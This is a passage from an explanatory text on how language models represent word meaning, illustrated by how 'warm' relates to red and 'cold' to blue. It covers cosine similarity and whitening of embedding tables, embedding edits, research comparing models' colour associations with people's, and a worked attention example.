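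An axis from cold to warm might therefore measure pleasantness as well as temperature. One way to check is to build a good–bad axis too, scale it to length 1, and subtract the part of the temperature axis that lies along it:

remaining axis = axis − (axis · g) × g

where g is the good–bad axis. If "red" still scores higher than "blue" on the remaining axis, the good–bad scale doesn't explain the difference.

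### When cosine similarity misleads

The agreement with people is better than one might expect, given that training doesn't control the cosines directly. A model's predictions depend on dot products, and many different tables give the same dot products.

Take the invented vectors from the beginning, warm = (3, 4), red = (4, 3) and blue = (−4, 3), as rows of an output table. If we multiply the first number in every row by 4 and divide the first number in every final vector by 4, all the scores stay the same. The cosines don't:

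| Change to the first number in each row | Cosine of warm and red | Cosine of warm and blue |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0 |
| multiplied by 4 | 0.99 | −0.87 |
| divided by 4 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The three versions make identical predictions, yet "warm" and "blue" are nearly opposite in one of them and nearly parallel in another.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that training can leave cosines undetermined in recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item. They compared two ways of penalising large numbers during training. Penalising only the product of the user and item tables leaves the scale of each dimension open, so the cosines are not unique. If the vectors have as many numbers as there are items, one permissible scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Penalising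 each table separately makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily the best measure of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they did not test any.

They also suggest avoiding the problem by multiplying the two tables back together and comparing items by their predicted scores. The equivalent for a language model would be to compare the scores that two words receive across many prompts.

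Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault rather than cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, and there are enough vectors in varied directions, the dimensions can't be stretched freely because stretching would change the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Most language models don't constrain their embedding tables this way during training, so the remedy is usually unavailable to someone analysing a finished model.

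A language model's output table and final vectors can be changed together even more freely. Park and colleagues point out that you can multiply every row of the table by any invertible matrix and compensate in the final vectors without changing any probability. A tied table can't be changed as freely, because its rows must also work as inputs. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a separate input embedding table, because its rows pass through all the layers.

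Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried such changes on two small image-recognition networks. The predictions stayed the same, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in the two lists). This means that one or two neighbours in ten changed on average.

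Cosine could still be informative in practice if training favours some of the equivalent tables over others. The 2024 paper *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* analyses a mathematical model of language in which gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's numbers in small steps, can favour solutions where independent concepts are almost perpendicular. The correlations with human ratings also suggest that the cosines in trained tables are far from arbitrary.

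Word frequency is another source of error, at least for contextual vectors. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an older Google model, using pairs of sentences that share a word in either the same sense or different senses. They counted the senses as the same if the cosine between the word's two vectors passed about 0.8. Among the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, people had judged 54% to have the same meaning, but the cosine test picked out only 25%. Frequent words had lower cosines even after the researchers controlled for each word's number of senses. They suspect this is because a frequent word's vectors cover a larger region. A simple correction for frequency hardly improved the match with people's ratings.

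In later layers, "red" might therefore seem further from "warm" than "crimson" does simply because "red" is more common. This explanation doesn't apply to the embedding table, where each word has only one vector. But LLaMA-2's output table has a frequency direction, so frequency might also distort comparisons in the embedding table, and it is best to compare words that are about equally common.

### Whitening

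Since many tables are equivalent, Park and colleagues propose a principle for choosing one. Some concepts can vary independently. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" combine two genders with two languages in every possible way. Park and colleagues argue that the directions for such concepts should be perpendicular, and they call a dot product with this property a causal inner product. On the assumption that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

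⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output table, which records how much its rows vary in each direction. Other formulas would also meet their conditions, and they have no principle for preferring this one. Using it amounts to whitening the table, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the rows vary equally in all directions.

The four-word example shows what whitening does. If we first subtract the average row, only the two stronger of its three patterns remain: temperatures against colours, and "warm" and "red" against "cold" and "blue". Whitening makes them equally strong, and the words become

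warm = (1, 1), cold = (1, −1), red = (−1, 1), blue = (−1, −1)

"Cold" no longer ranks ahead of "red", but both now have a cosine of 0 with "warm", as if neither were related to it.

Whitening is useful for changing one concept at a time. Park and colleagues used it to compute an edit from the male-to-female direction and added it to LLaMA-2's final vector after the words "Long live the". As they strengthened the edit, "queen" became the most probable next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Edits in this direction didn't change the relative odds of "king" and "King".

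Whitening makes measurements of association somewhat worse. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the models' tables, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which would turn a correlation of 0.50 into 0.40. Their explanation is that the overlaps between scales are part of what the words mean. People, like the models, link softness with kindness, and whitening removes some of what the two scales share.

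Whitening the table can also make concepts look independent when they aren't. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* repeated the approach with words for emotions. It reported that words for joy were almost perpendicular to words for sadness after whitening, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Random categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", were also nearly perpendicular, as were directions from an untrained table of random numbers. A cosine near 0 in a whitened table is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent.

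Cosines that stay well above 0 are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined 28 directions between pairs of European languages, such as from English to French, in three models. Most directions that shared no language were nearly perpendicular to each other after whitening, and the remaining overlaps tended to follow known similarities between languages.

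### Moving a word and asking again

A correlation with human ratings shows that the table contains an association, but the layers might not use it. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with the row edits described earlier. They first asked the Gemma 3 models whether they associated a word more with one antonym or the other, and supplied the beginning of the answer so that the next word would be one of the two. If the antonyms had probabilities p and q, they recorded p/(p + q). They averaged this figure over ten antonym pairs and both orders of each pair. Next, they moved the word's row along one of the axes by 0.35 times the row's length, scaled it back to its original length and asked again.

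This edit is modest. A row that starts perpendicular to the axis ends up with a cosine of 0.33 with the axis and 0.94 with the original row. In preliminary tests, a shift of this size preserved the word's basic meaning and kept the model's answers coherent.

Such an edit also moves the word along every other axis that isn't perpendicular to the first, which would explain why "winter" became kinder as well as more beautiful. If the two axes have a cosine of 0.3, a shift of 0.35 along one is also a shift of about 0.1 along the other. In general, the higher the cosine between two axes, the more an edit along one changed the models' answers about the other. This would not have happened if the edits had merely confused the models. In the model with 1 billion parameters, these side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. They were smaller in the two larger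 models but still substantial.

Because Gemma's tables are tied, editing "winter" also changes its row in the output table. This shouldn't affect the result, since the two possible answers are other words, whose rows stay the same.

To apply the test to "warm", one would move its row towards "cold" and compare how likely the model is to give "red" or "blue" as its colour before and after the move. A shift of the same size along an unrelated axis, such as foolish–wise, would serve as a control. If only the first shift makes "red" less likely, the model uses the temperature information in the row to choose a colour. If neither shift does, "red" may depend on something else in the row, such as the painter's sense of "warm".

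Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a better measure of change than probability. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.98 only to 0.99. An edit can therefore have a real effect that hardly shows in the probabilities when the model is almost certain.

### The same scales inside the layers

The layers could turn the contents of the table into something quite different, so Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same scales among contextual vectors from the lower and middle layers. They gave two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, four short prompts about each of 360 words, such as a request to define it. They averaged each word's vectors over all its tokens and prompts, so words with several tokens were no longer a problem. They built 32 axes from antonyms as before.

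The correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to just over 0.8. These results don't establish that the layers match people better than the embedding table does, because the two studies used different models and somewhat different words and scales, and Kozlowski and Boutyline chose their layers after preliminary tests of where the structure was clear. The first three dimensions again accounted for much of the variation among the axes, more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9% for unrelated axes. As a group, these three dimensions closely matched the three from the survey, but good–bad was the only survey dimension that closely matched a single model dimension.

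Kozlowski and Boutyline also edited the contextual vectors, moving each vector along an axis by a third of its length. They made the edit in one layer and only at the word's positions, so it could affect the answer only through the later layers. Side effects again increased with the cosine between the axes. In Qwen3 1.7B, many effects looked close to zero until the researchers measured them in log-odds, because the original probabilities were near 0 or 1.

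The 70-billion-parameter model was about ten times less sensitive to the edits than the small one, in both intended effects and side effects. If an edit to "warm" in a large model barely changes the odds of "red", the edit may be too weak. One should first check that the same edit changes the answer to a direct question, such as whether "warm" is closer to "hot" or "cold".

An edit that changes the odds of some words may not change what the model writes. Marinov and colleagues found that adding their language directions to a model's vectors shifted the log-odds of many words but gave only limited control over the text it generated.

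### Models whose embedding table contains no meaning

Editing rows shows that ordinary models use the meaning in their embedding tables. To find out whether a model needs meaning there, Andrey Bochkov trained models whose tables contain none. In his first experiment, reported in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), he drew each token as a small picture of its characters, compressed the picture into a vector, and kept the vectors fixed throughout training. The vectors clustered by token length rather than by meaning, and "warm" is presumably closer to "worm" than to "hot".

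The models, which had up to 0.5 billion parameters, still learned to predict text about as well as models with ordinary embedding tables. Even vectors made from random noise worked, although the models took 5 to 10 times as long to learn.

Bochkov also reports that one model with a fixed table scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, while the corresponding ordinary model scored 11.4%. He takes this as a sign that fixed tables help with reasoning. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the difference is weak evidence for any advantage.

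Two later experiments reduced each token to a serial number. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) numbered 65,536 tokens, wrote each number as 16 binary digits and repeated the digits 64 times to get a vector of 1,024 numbers. The cosine between two tokens' vectors then depends only on how many 1s each code has and how many of them are in the same places. For example, if the codes for "warm" and "red" each had eight 1s, four of them in the same places, the cosine would be 4/8 = 0.5. Training could not change this value, and it would not depend on what the words mean.

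Bochkov trained each version three times and measured perplexity on new text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The average perplexity was 2.36 with the binary codes and 2.44 with a learned table. This gap is smaller than the differences between runs of the same version, so the two versions did about equally well.

In larger models, a learned table did help. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One had a learned table, and the other four used variants of the binary code:

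| Test | Learned table | Fixed codes |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
| HellaSwag (choose the most plausible continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| PIQA (choose the better solution to an everyday physical problem) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |

Bochkov trained each of these models only once, but the model with the learned table did better than all four models with fixed codes on all three tests. Those four still did far better than guessing, which would give 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on PIQA.

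None of these experiments tested colours. They also left the output table trainable, so some of the meaning could have ended up there rather than in the layers. But they show that a model can use related words sensibly even when those words are not close in the embedding table. Training does put meaning into the embedding tables of ordinary models, and changing that meaning changes their answers. In his 2025 paper, Bochkov concludes that meaning is not a property of the embedding table at all, which is too strong for these models.

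A high score for "red" on the temperature axis of an ordinary model's embedding table is some reason to expect the model to output "red" as the colour of "warm". A low score doesn't rule this out, because the model's layers can supply a link that the table lacks.

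## How to check the model's colour associations against people's

Asking the model which colours go with "warm", then comparing its answers with people's, is a more direct check than measuring the embedding table. People link most words to several colours, some strongly and some weakly, so comparing the whole pattern is more informative than comparing a single answer such as "red".

### Why one answer is not enough

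Suppose that people and two models rate how well each of five colours goes with "warm", on a scale from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented:

| | red | orange | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

People rate orange highest for "warm", while both models rate red highest, so both would fail a test that compared only the top answer. But model A's ratings correlate with people's at 0.97, and model B's at only 0.11, mainly because model B also links "warm" to blue.

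With an open model, one could instead use the probability of each colour word as the next token. The probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so a high value for "red" leaves less for "orange". They also partly reflect how common each colour's name is. With ratings, several colours can score high at once, including shades that have no common name.

Models also seem to match people more closely when they give ratings than when they answer open questions. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes tests in which 21 models freely listed properties of a concept and, in a separate task, rated how strongly they related a word to each of 14 given dimensions of meaning. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of about 0.87. On the 93 words that both tasks shared, the models reached 78% of the human maximum when rating but only 32% when listing.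 So a model that doesn't mention orange when asked about "warm" may still rate orange highly.

### GPT-4's ratings of 71 colours

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) compares the colour associations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with people's. It tests 71 colours against 70 concepts, from concrete ones such as "banana" and "celery" to abstract ones such as "justice" and "love". The colours were spread across CIELAB, a colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different.

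The human ratings came from 720 participants, about 50 for each concept. They saw one patch of colour at a time and rated it on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". GPT-4 received each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use (#FF0000 is pure red). The prompt described the model as an expert on associations between colours and concepts, and asked for a number from 0 to 1 with three decimal places. GPT-4 rated every pair of concept and colour once, which gave 4,970 ratings.

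To interpret the results, one needs to know how well people agree with each other. For each concept, Mukherjee and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves, averaged the ratings in each half and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 50 times. Since half a sample gives noisier averages than a full one, they also applied the standard correction:

corrected correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

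For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.87, the corrected figure is 0.93, which was the average across the 70 concepts.

The correlation between GPT-4's colour associations and people's averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. The model nearly matched the human figure for "lion" but fell well short for "boat". Even familiar fruits differed, with correlations of 0.90 for "apple" and 0.61 for "strawberry".

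Mukherjee and colleagues then tried two changes. Before rating anything, people had looked at all 71 colours and thought about which ones they associated most and least with each concept. Adding an equivalent instruction to the prompt, which the researchers call anchoring, made no significant difference on average. It helped with "above" and hurt with "train". Next, they went back to the original prompt, raised the temperature from 0 to 1 and averaged ten ratings for each pair. This helped slightly:

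| Method | Average correlation with people | Concepts with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, temperature 0 | 0.67 | 59 of 70 |
| One rating with anchoring, temperature 0 | 0.66 | 63 of 70 |
| Average of ten ratings, temperature 1 | 0.69 | 61 of 70 |

Most of the gain came from the first three ratings or so, which makes the last method affordable.

Averaging the ratings works here because they all refer to the same colour. Averaging the colours themselves is riskier. In *What is the Color of Serendipity?*, Salim, Pial and Mueller (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to name a single colour for each phrase. On their measure of colour difference, the average of five sampled colours had an error of 24.1, compared with 21.4 for one answer at temperature 0. A likely reason is that two sensible answers, such as red and blue, can average to a colour that doesn't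 suit the phrase, such as purple.

Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) published the GPT-4 study in the journal *Cognitive Science* under the same title as the preprint. They report that GPT-4 outperforms the best methods for estimating associations from images, whereas the preprint called it comparable to them. For 14 fruits and vegetables, the preprint gives an average correlation of 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.71 for one such method. The journal version adds a test in which people interpreted the colours in charts. Palettes based on GPT-4's ratings worked, and some worked better than palettes based on people's ratings.

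The raters were undergraduates in the United States, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The 70 concepts did not include "warm" or "cold".

### Specific concepts are easier than vague ones

GPT-4 agreed with people more on concrete concepts than on abstract ones, with a correlation of 0.42 between agreement and concreteness. Agreement correlated more strongly with specificity (0.57), which is how much a concept's associations concentrate on a few colours.

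Specificity is based on entropy, a measure of spread:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all colours)

Here p is a colour's share of the concept's total association. The more specific the concept, the lower the entropy. The entropy is log 71, or 4.26, if a concept goes equally well with all 71 colours, and log 5, or 1.61, if it goes equally well with five colours and not at all with the rest.

Concrete concepts tend to have more specific colour associations than abstract ones, but there are many exceptions. "Carrot" and "bird" are both concrete, yet only carrots have a characteristic colour. Among abstract concepts, "love" has more specific associations than "leisure". When Mukherjee and colleagues used both specificity and concreteness to predict GPT-4's agreement with people, specificity helped predict it, but concreteness did not significantly improve the prediction. The other two methods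 gave the same result.

Part of the gap could come from how correlation is calculated. If people rate all colours about the same for a concept, there is little variation for the model to match, and small errors lower the correlation. People also agreed less about vague concepts, but their agreement was still high on average, so noise in the human ratings can't explain most of the gap.

Salim and colleagues give abstractness a larger role. They trained three models to turn phrases into colours, using a collection of more than 30,000 colour names, and tested them alongside GPT-4o mini. All the models made larger errors when the phrase was more abstract and when its colour was more ambiguous. However, the researchers estimated ambiguity from the cosines between word vectors and ten colour words, not from people's ratings. If that estimate misses some of the real ambiguity, some of the error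 attributed to abstractness could be due to ambiguity instead. Their correct answers also came from how people had named colours, not from which colours people associate with a concept. The GPT-4 study is the better guide to association, though it covers only 70 concepts and one model.

For "warm", this suggests first measuring how specific people's colour associations are. If their ratings concentrate on red, orange and yellow, a good model's ratings should be close to theirs. "Cold" may be harder. Salim and colleagues list it, along with "freedom", as an example of an abstract or ambiguous term.

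### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, tested associations in the other direction, from colour to word. They gave models a colour, had them choose one of ten words in Japanese, and compared the choices with those of 12,369 people in Japan. The test used 17 colours and eight sets of words, such as tastes, emotions and landscapes.

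Newer models chose people's favourite word more often. The rate was near the 10% expected by chance for GPT-3 and about 20% for versions of GPT-4. For GPT-4o, it was about 40% when colours were given as codes and 50% when they were given as images. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 16 to 70% for GPT-4o with images. These figures can't be compared with the 0.67 for GPT-4 because they count only the top answer, so a word that came a close second among people counts as a miss.

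Newer models' answers varied less than people's. The typical entropy of people's choices was about 1.9, which is as varied as an even choice among 6.7 of the ten words. GPT-4o always chose "spicy" as the taste of red. That was also people's most common answer, but some chose other tastes. But the study ran the models at a temperature of 0, so a model's answer could vary only when the researchers shuffled the order of the words. Its underlying probabilities could have been more evenly spread than its answers. Sampling at a higher temperature or reading the probabilities directly would give a better comparison of the spread.

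All the models did poorly on blue, greyish blue, purple and light purple, often no better than chance. In the landscape set, whose ten words included "cold", GPT-4o with images matched people well except on navy, blue, greyish blue and light purple. People could well call some of these colours cold, so a model's link from blue to "cold" may be less reliable than its link from red to "warm".

### Evidence on warm with red and cold with blue

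People's association of red with warmth is well established. *Colour-Temperature Correspondences* (Ho, Van Doorn and colleagues, 2014) used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people respond when two things share a response. Participants had to put red together with "warm" in half of the trials and with "cold" in the other half, as described in The Conversation's *Is red warmer than blue?*. They responded faster when red went with "warm".

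This shows that red suits "warm" better than it suits "cold", but not that red suits "warm" better than orange does. In *Verbal and Cross-Modal Ratings of Music*, participants who had not yet seen the names of the colours described coloured icons in their own words. "Warm" made up 18% of their words for orange, and "cold" made up 14% of their words for blue. Orange could therefore be a strong alternative to red. But a colour's link to a word can differ in strength from the word's link to the colour. People might describe orange as "warm" more often than as anything else and still choose red when asked for the colour of "warm".

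*Comparing AI and Human Emotional Responses to Color* (Zheng and Xu, 2025) comes closest to the question for AI systems, though it also tests the link from colour to word. Zheng and Xu had AI rate colours on scales such as warm–cool and heavy–light and compared the ratings with people's. The AI was highly accurate on these two scales, and often more consistent than people, but it did worse on scales such as modern–classical.

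None of these studies measures how strongly a language model links the word "warm" to red, or "cold" to blue. A researcher could easily adapt the method used for GPT-4. They would ask the model to rate each of the 71 colours in a separate prompt, average at least three ratings per colour at a temperature of 1, and then have about 50 people rate the same colours.

It also helps to include "cold". A model might give bright colours high ratings whatever the word, which would raise its correlation with people's ratings for "warm" without any knowledge of temperature. If the model's ratings for "warm" match people's ratings for "warm" but not their ratings for "cold", brightness alone doesn't explain the match.

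### Whether text is enough to learn colour

Researchers disagree about how much of people's colour knowledge a model can learn from text alone, without seeing red or feeling warmth.

*ColorGPT* (2025) reports that Abdou and colleagues (2021) and Loyola and colleagues (2023) studied whether language models' vectors for colour names have the same arrangement as colours in spaces such as CIELAB. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work that recovered a colour's coordinates from a model's contextual vectors for its name. The ring of hues described earlier is consistent with that work. So are the results in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, where Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours are and reconstructed the colour wheel from the answers.

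However, Fukushima and colleagues note that in the study by Loyola and colleagues, the match dropped considerably for abstract or subjective descriptions of colours. The model was still good at comparing colour descriptions with one another. A model can therefore capture how colours relate to each other and still link a less literal description to the wrong colour, which is closer to the problem with "warm".

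Blind people provide another test, since they too must learn about colour without seeing it. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) cites a 1992 study in which blind people could distinguish warm colours from cool ones. It also reanalyses an experiment by Saysani and colleagues, in which 20 sighted people and 12 people blind from birth rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold–hot and calm–angry. Some blind participants' ratings were very similar to those of sighted people, but the blind group varied more. Across the whole project, the colours differed most on the cold–hot scale.

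To test whether text contains these associations, van Paridon and colleagues trained word vectors on collections of English text. For each scale, they built a semantic axis from a single pair of opposites and scored the colour words on it. With vectors trained on fiction, a score one standard deviation higher predicted a rating 0.68 standard deviations higher among sighted people and 0.46 among blind people. These figures cover all 17 scales together, so the effect for cold–hot alone could be larger or smaller.

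Vectors from fiction did better than those from a general web collection about ten times as large. The researchers suggest that novels contain more expressions such as "turning blue with cold" or "green with jealousy". As with the stargazing guides, the type of text may have mattered more than the amount.

They also removed possible sources of the associations and trained the vectors again:

- Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales made no meaningful difference.
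- Deleting sentences with close neighbours of the scale words, such as "snow" for "cold", weakened the associations.
- Deleting sentences with any of 242 words that people had named as examples, such as something both red and fast, weakened them sharply.

As with the months of the year, then, most of the link runs through third words.

Douglas Guilbeault, Ethan Nadler and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases by asking more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colourblind men which of 12 colours best matched various words (Savchuk, 2025, *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*). The words included emotions, school subjects, numbers and made-up words such as "gricker". The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model trained on text alone, each question more than 100 times.

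For a typical word, 20 to 40% of people in each group agreed on a colour, compared with 8% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its answers didn't always match people's. It linked "math" to blue more strongly than people did, and it linked "gricker" to green, while people most often chose grey. When asked for the opposite of a word's colour, it often gave very different answers from people. For "math", people most often chose pink as the opposite, while the model most often chose purple.

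The researchers also asked for explanations, this time including painters. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* reports that people often referred to their own experience of colour, and that painters gave the most perceptually rich interpretations. The model often failed to explain its choices or to interpret new metaphors such as "a very pink party".

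Guilbeault's main argument against learning from text alone is based on the colourblind men's answers. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), he reasons that if these men made up for what they can't see by learning patterns in language, their answers should resemble the model's. Instead, their answers were much closer to those of men with normal vision. He concludes that colourblind people also draw on emotions, sounds and the colours or shades they do see.

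Similarly, the vectors trained on fiction predicted blind people's ratings less well than sighted people's. But there were only 12 blind participants, and their ratings varied more, which would weaken any prediction.

Those who think text is enough can reply that the experiment tested only one old model. A pattern GPT-3.5 didn't find could still be in the text, and a stronger model might learn it. Having a body is also not the only difference between a colourblind man and GPT-3.5, so the gap between their answers has many possible causes. GPT-3.5 formed stable associations even for invented words, which Guilbeault himself takes as a sign that colour experience is deeply embedded in language.

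GPT-4's training included images, so its ratings are weaker evidence that text alone can teach colour associations. Web pages also contain colour codes next to descriptions of what they depict, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models learn from these pairs. The word vectors are better evidence because they were trained only on ordinary text. They show that text carries much of the information behind common associations, such as "hot" with red. The experiment with GPT-3.5 gives some reason to doubt that this extends to new metaphors and opposites, but it can't distinguish the limits of text from the limits of that model.

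### Whether pictures help

Models trained on pictures have so far shown modest gains over text-only models, even though they have visual information that text-only models lack. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's training on images did not necessarily improve its judgements about visual qualities in particular. Salim and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a model trained on text, with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. When they left the models' weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on to predict colours, CLIP had an error of 16.5 and RoBERTa 18.5. After they trained both models fully on colour names, the gap shrank to less than one point.

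Image generators also learn from pictures and captions. *ColorConceptBench* (Ruan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with 168 designers, who coloured in line drawings of 1,281 concepts. Some concepts were plain objects, such as a mango or a cabin. Others added a visible state ("rotten mango") or a mood ("lonely cabin"). The researchers sorted the results into the same 71 colours as the GPT-4 study.

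Most of the generators did best on plain objects. In natural-looking images, their average correlation with the designers was 0.67 for plain objects and 0.64 for objects with a mood. The hue of the main colour was off by an average of 36 degrees on the colour wheel for plain objects and 54 degrees for objects with a mood. One exception was Sana-1.5, which had a slightly higher correlation for objects with a mood.

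This comparison isn't entirely fair, because only buildings and landscapes came with moods, while the plain objects also included fruit and vegetables. A lemon has a more specific colour than a cabin, which could explain part of the drop.

A second measure avoids the problem by comparing each object with and without its adjective. The generators changed the colours 78% as much as the designers did when the adjective described a visible state, and 69% as much when it described a mood. The generator OmniGen2 gave a cosy cabin and a lonely cabin nearly the same colours. Larger changes are not always better, however. Qwen-Image could turn a polluted lake entirely the colour of mud, where designers usually kept some of the blue. Qwen-Image was the largest of the seven generators, but size made no consistent difference.

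Ruan and colleagues left out purely abstract subjects such as "happy", because a generator could draw almost anything for them. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, included such words. They collected colour choices for 100 words from 325 people, using the 480-colour board of a party game. They then tested 162 models of the same type as CLIP by finding the colour patches whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity with each word's vector. The models did well on foods and plants and badly on abstract words, matters of taste and popular culture. For some words they chose the same blue, apparently as a default when no other colour fitted. Models trained on carefully selected data had fewer severe errors than those trained on larger, unfiltered collections.

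A model's answer of blue for "cold" could match people's by accident. Asking it about a few unrelated or made-up words would expose this. If it also answers blue for "gricker", its answer for "cold" is no evidence that it links cold with blue.

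## How the surrounding words change a word's meaning inside the model

The row for "warm" in the embedding table never changes, so the surrounding words can affect "warm" only inside the layers. Attention and the feed-forward networks both add to the running vector at each position, so a reader can follow a small example by hand.

### Attention step by step

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side and have their own matrices. In the prompt "The colour that goes with warm is", a head updates the vector at "warm" as follows:

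1. It multiplies the vector at "warm" by its query matrix to get the query.
2. It multiplies the vector at each position up to and including "warm" by its key matrix to get one key per position.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Without this division, keys with more entries would tend to produce more extreme scores.
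4. It applies softmax to the scores to get weights that sum to 1.
5. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by its value matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights.
6. It multiplies the sum by its output matrix, and the layer adds the result to the vector at "warm".

If q is the query and k(j) is the key at position j, the weight of that position is

weight(j) = exp(q · k(j) / √d) / (sum of exp(q · k(i) / √d) over all positions i up to "warm")

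Multiplying an attention head's value and output matrices gives a single matrix that describes everything the head can add to the running vector (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, 2025).

Suppose one head's score, after the division by √d, is 1.61 for "colour" and 0 for each of the other five positions. Since exp(1.61) is about 5 and exp(0) is 1, "colour" gets a weight of 5/10 = 0.5 and each of the others gets 0.1. The numbers here and in the next two subsections are invented. The example also leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the vectors before each step.

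### How "colour" changes the kind of answer

The vectors from the four-word example can now serve as both embedding table and output table, as in a tied model. Their entries stand for fire, ice, weather and paint:

warm = (0.40, −0.67, 0.50, −1.00)

cold = (−0.67, 0.40, 0.50, −1.00)

red = (0.40, −0.67, −1.00, 0.50)

blue = (−0.67, 0.40, −1.00, 0.50)

Let the head's value and output matrices turn the vector at "colour" into (0, 0, −1.5, 1.5), and let the other positions contribute nothing. With a weight of 0.5, the head adds (0, 0, −0.75, 0.75) to the vector at "warm":

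(0.40, −0.67, 0.50, −1.00) + (0, 0, −0.75, 0.75) = (0.40, −0.67, −0.25, −0.25)

The model chooses its answer at "is", so a later layer has to copy this vector there. If it arrives unchanged and nothing else interferes, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Score from "warm" alone | Score after "colour" |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.72 | −0.41 |
| red | −0.40 | 0.73 |
| blue | −1.53 | −0.41 |

On its own, "warm" leads to "cold", the word most like it. Once "colour" has lowered the weather entry and raised the paint entry, "red" scores highest. "Red" and "blue" each gain about 1.1 points, and "cold" loses about 1.1. "Red" stays 1.14 points ahead of "blue" because the two have the same weather and paint entries, so adding "colour" changes the kind of answer but not which colour scores higher.

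"Warm" and "red" both score 0.73 here. If the head gave "colour" a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, "red" would score 0.95 and "warm" would score 0.50.

Next, the first matrix of the feed-forward network produces one number for each neuron, which is that neuron's activity. Negative numbers become zero. For example, one neuron might multiply the four entries by 1, −1, −1 and 1 and add the results. For "warm" alone, the sum is −0.43, so the neuron stays at zero. After attention adds the contribution from "colour", the sum is 1.07 and the neuron becomes active. For "cold" with the same contribution, the sum is −1.07, so the neuron stays at zero.

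This neuron is therefore active when "warm" and "colour" appear together, but not for "warm" alone or for "cold" with "colour". When it is active, the network's second matrix could add a vector that favours red or orange. A head with fixed weights can't do this, because it adds the same contribution from "colour" whether the other word is "warm" or "cold".

### How context changes the choice between red and blue

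If red and blue are the only candidates, a gap of 1.14 gives red a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.14), or 0.76. To change that, the context has to alter the entries for fire and ice. The simplest way is to add or subtract part of the semantic axis from cold to warm:

warm − cold = (1.07, −1.07, 0, 0)

| What the context adds | Score of red minus score of blue | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| half of warm − cold | 2.28 | 0.91 |
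| nothing (the default) | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| minus half of warm − cold | 0 | 0.50 |
| minus all of warm − cold | −1.14 | 0.24 |

The first row would suit a prompt such as "The embers were still warm, and their colour was". "Embers" supports the temperature sense of "warm" and the link with fire, so "red" should be more likely than it is by default.

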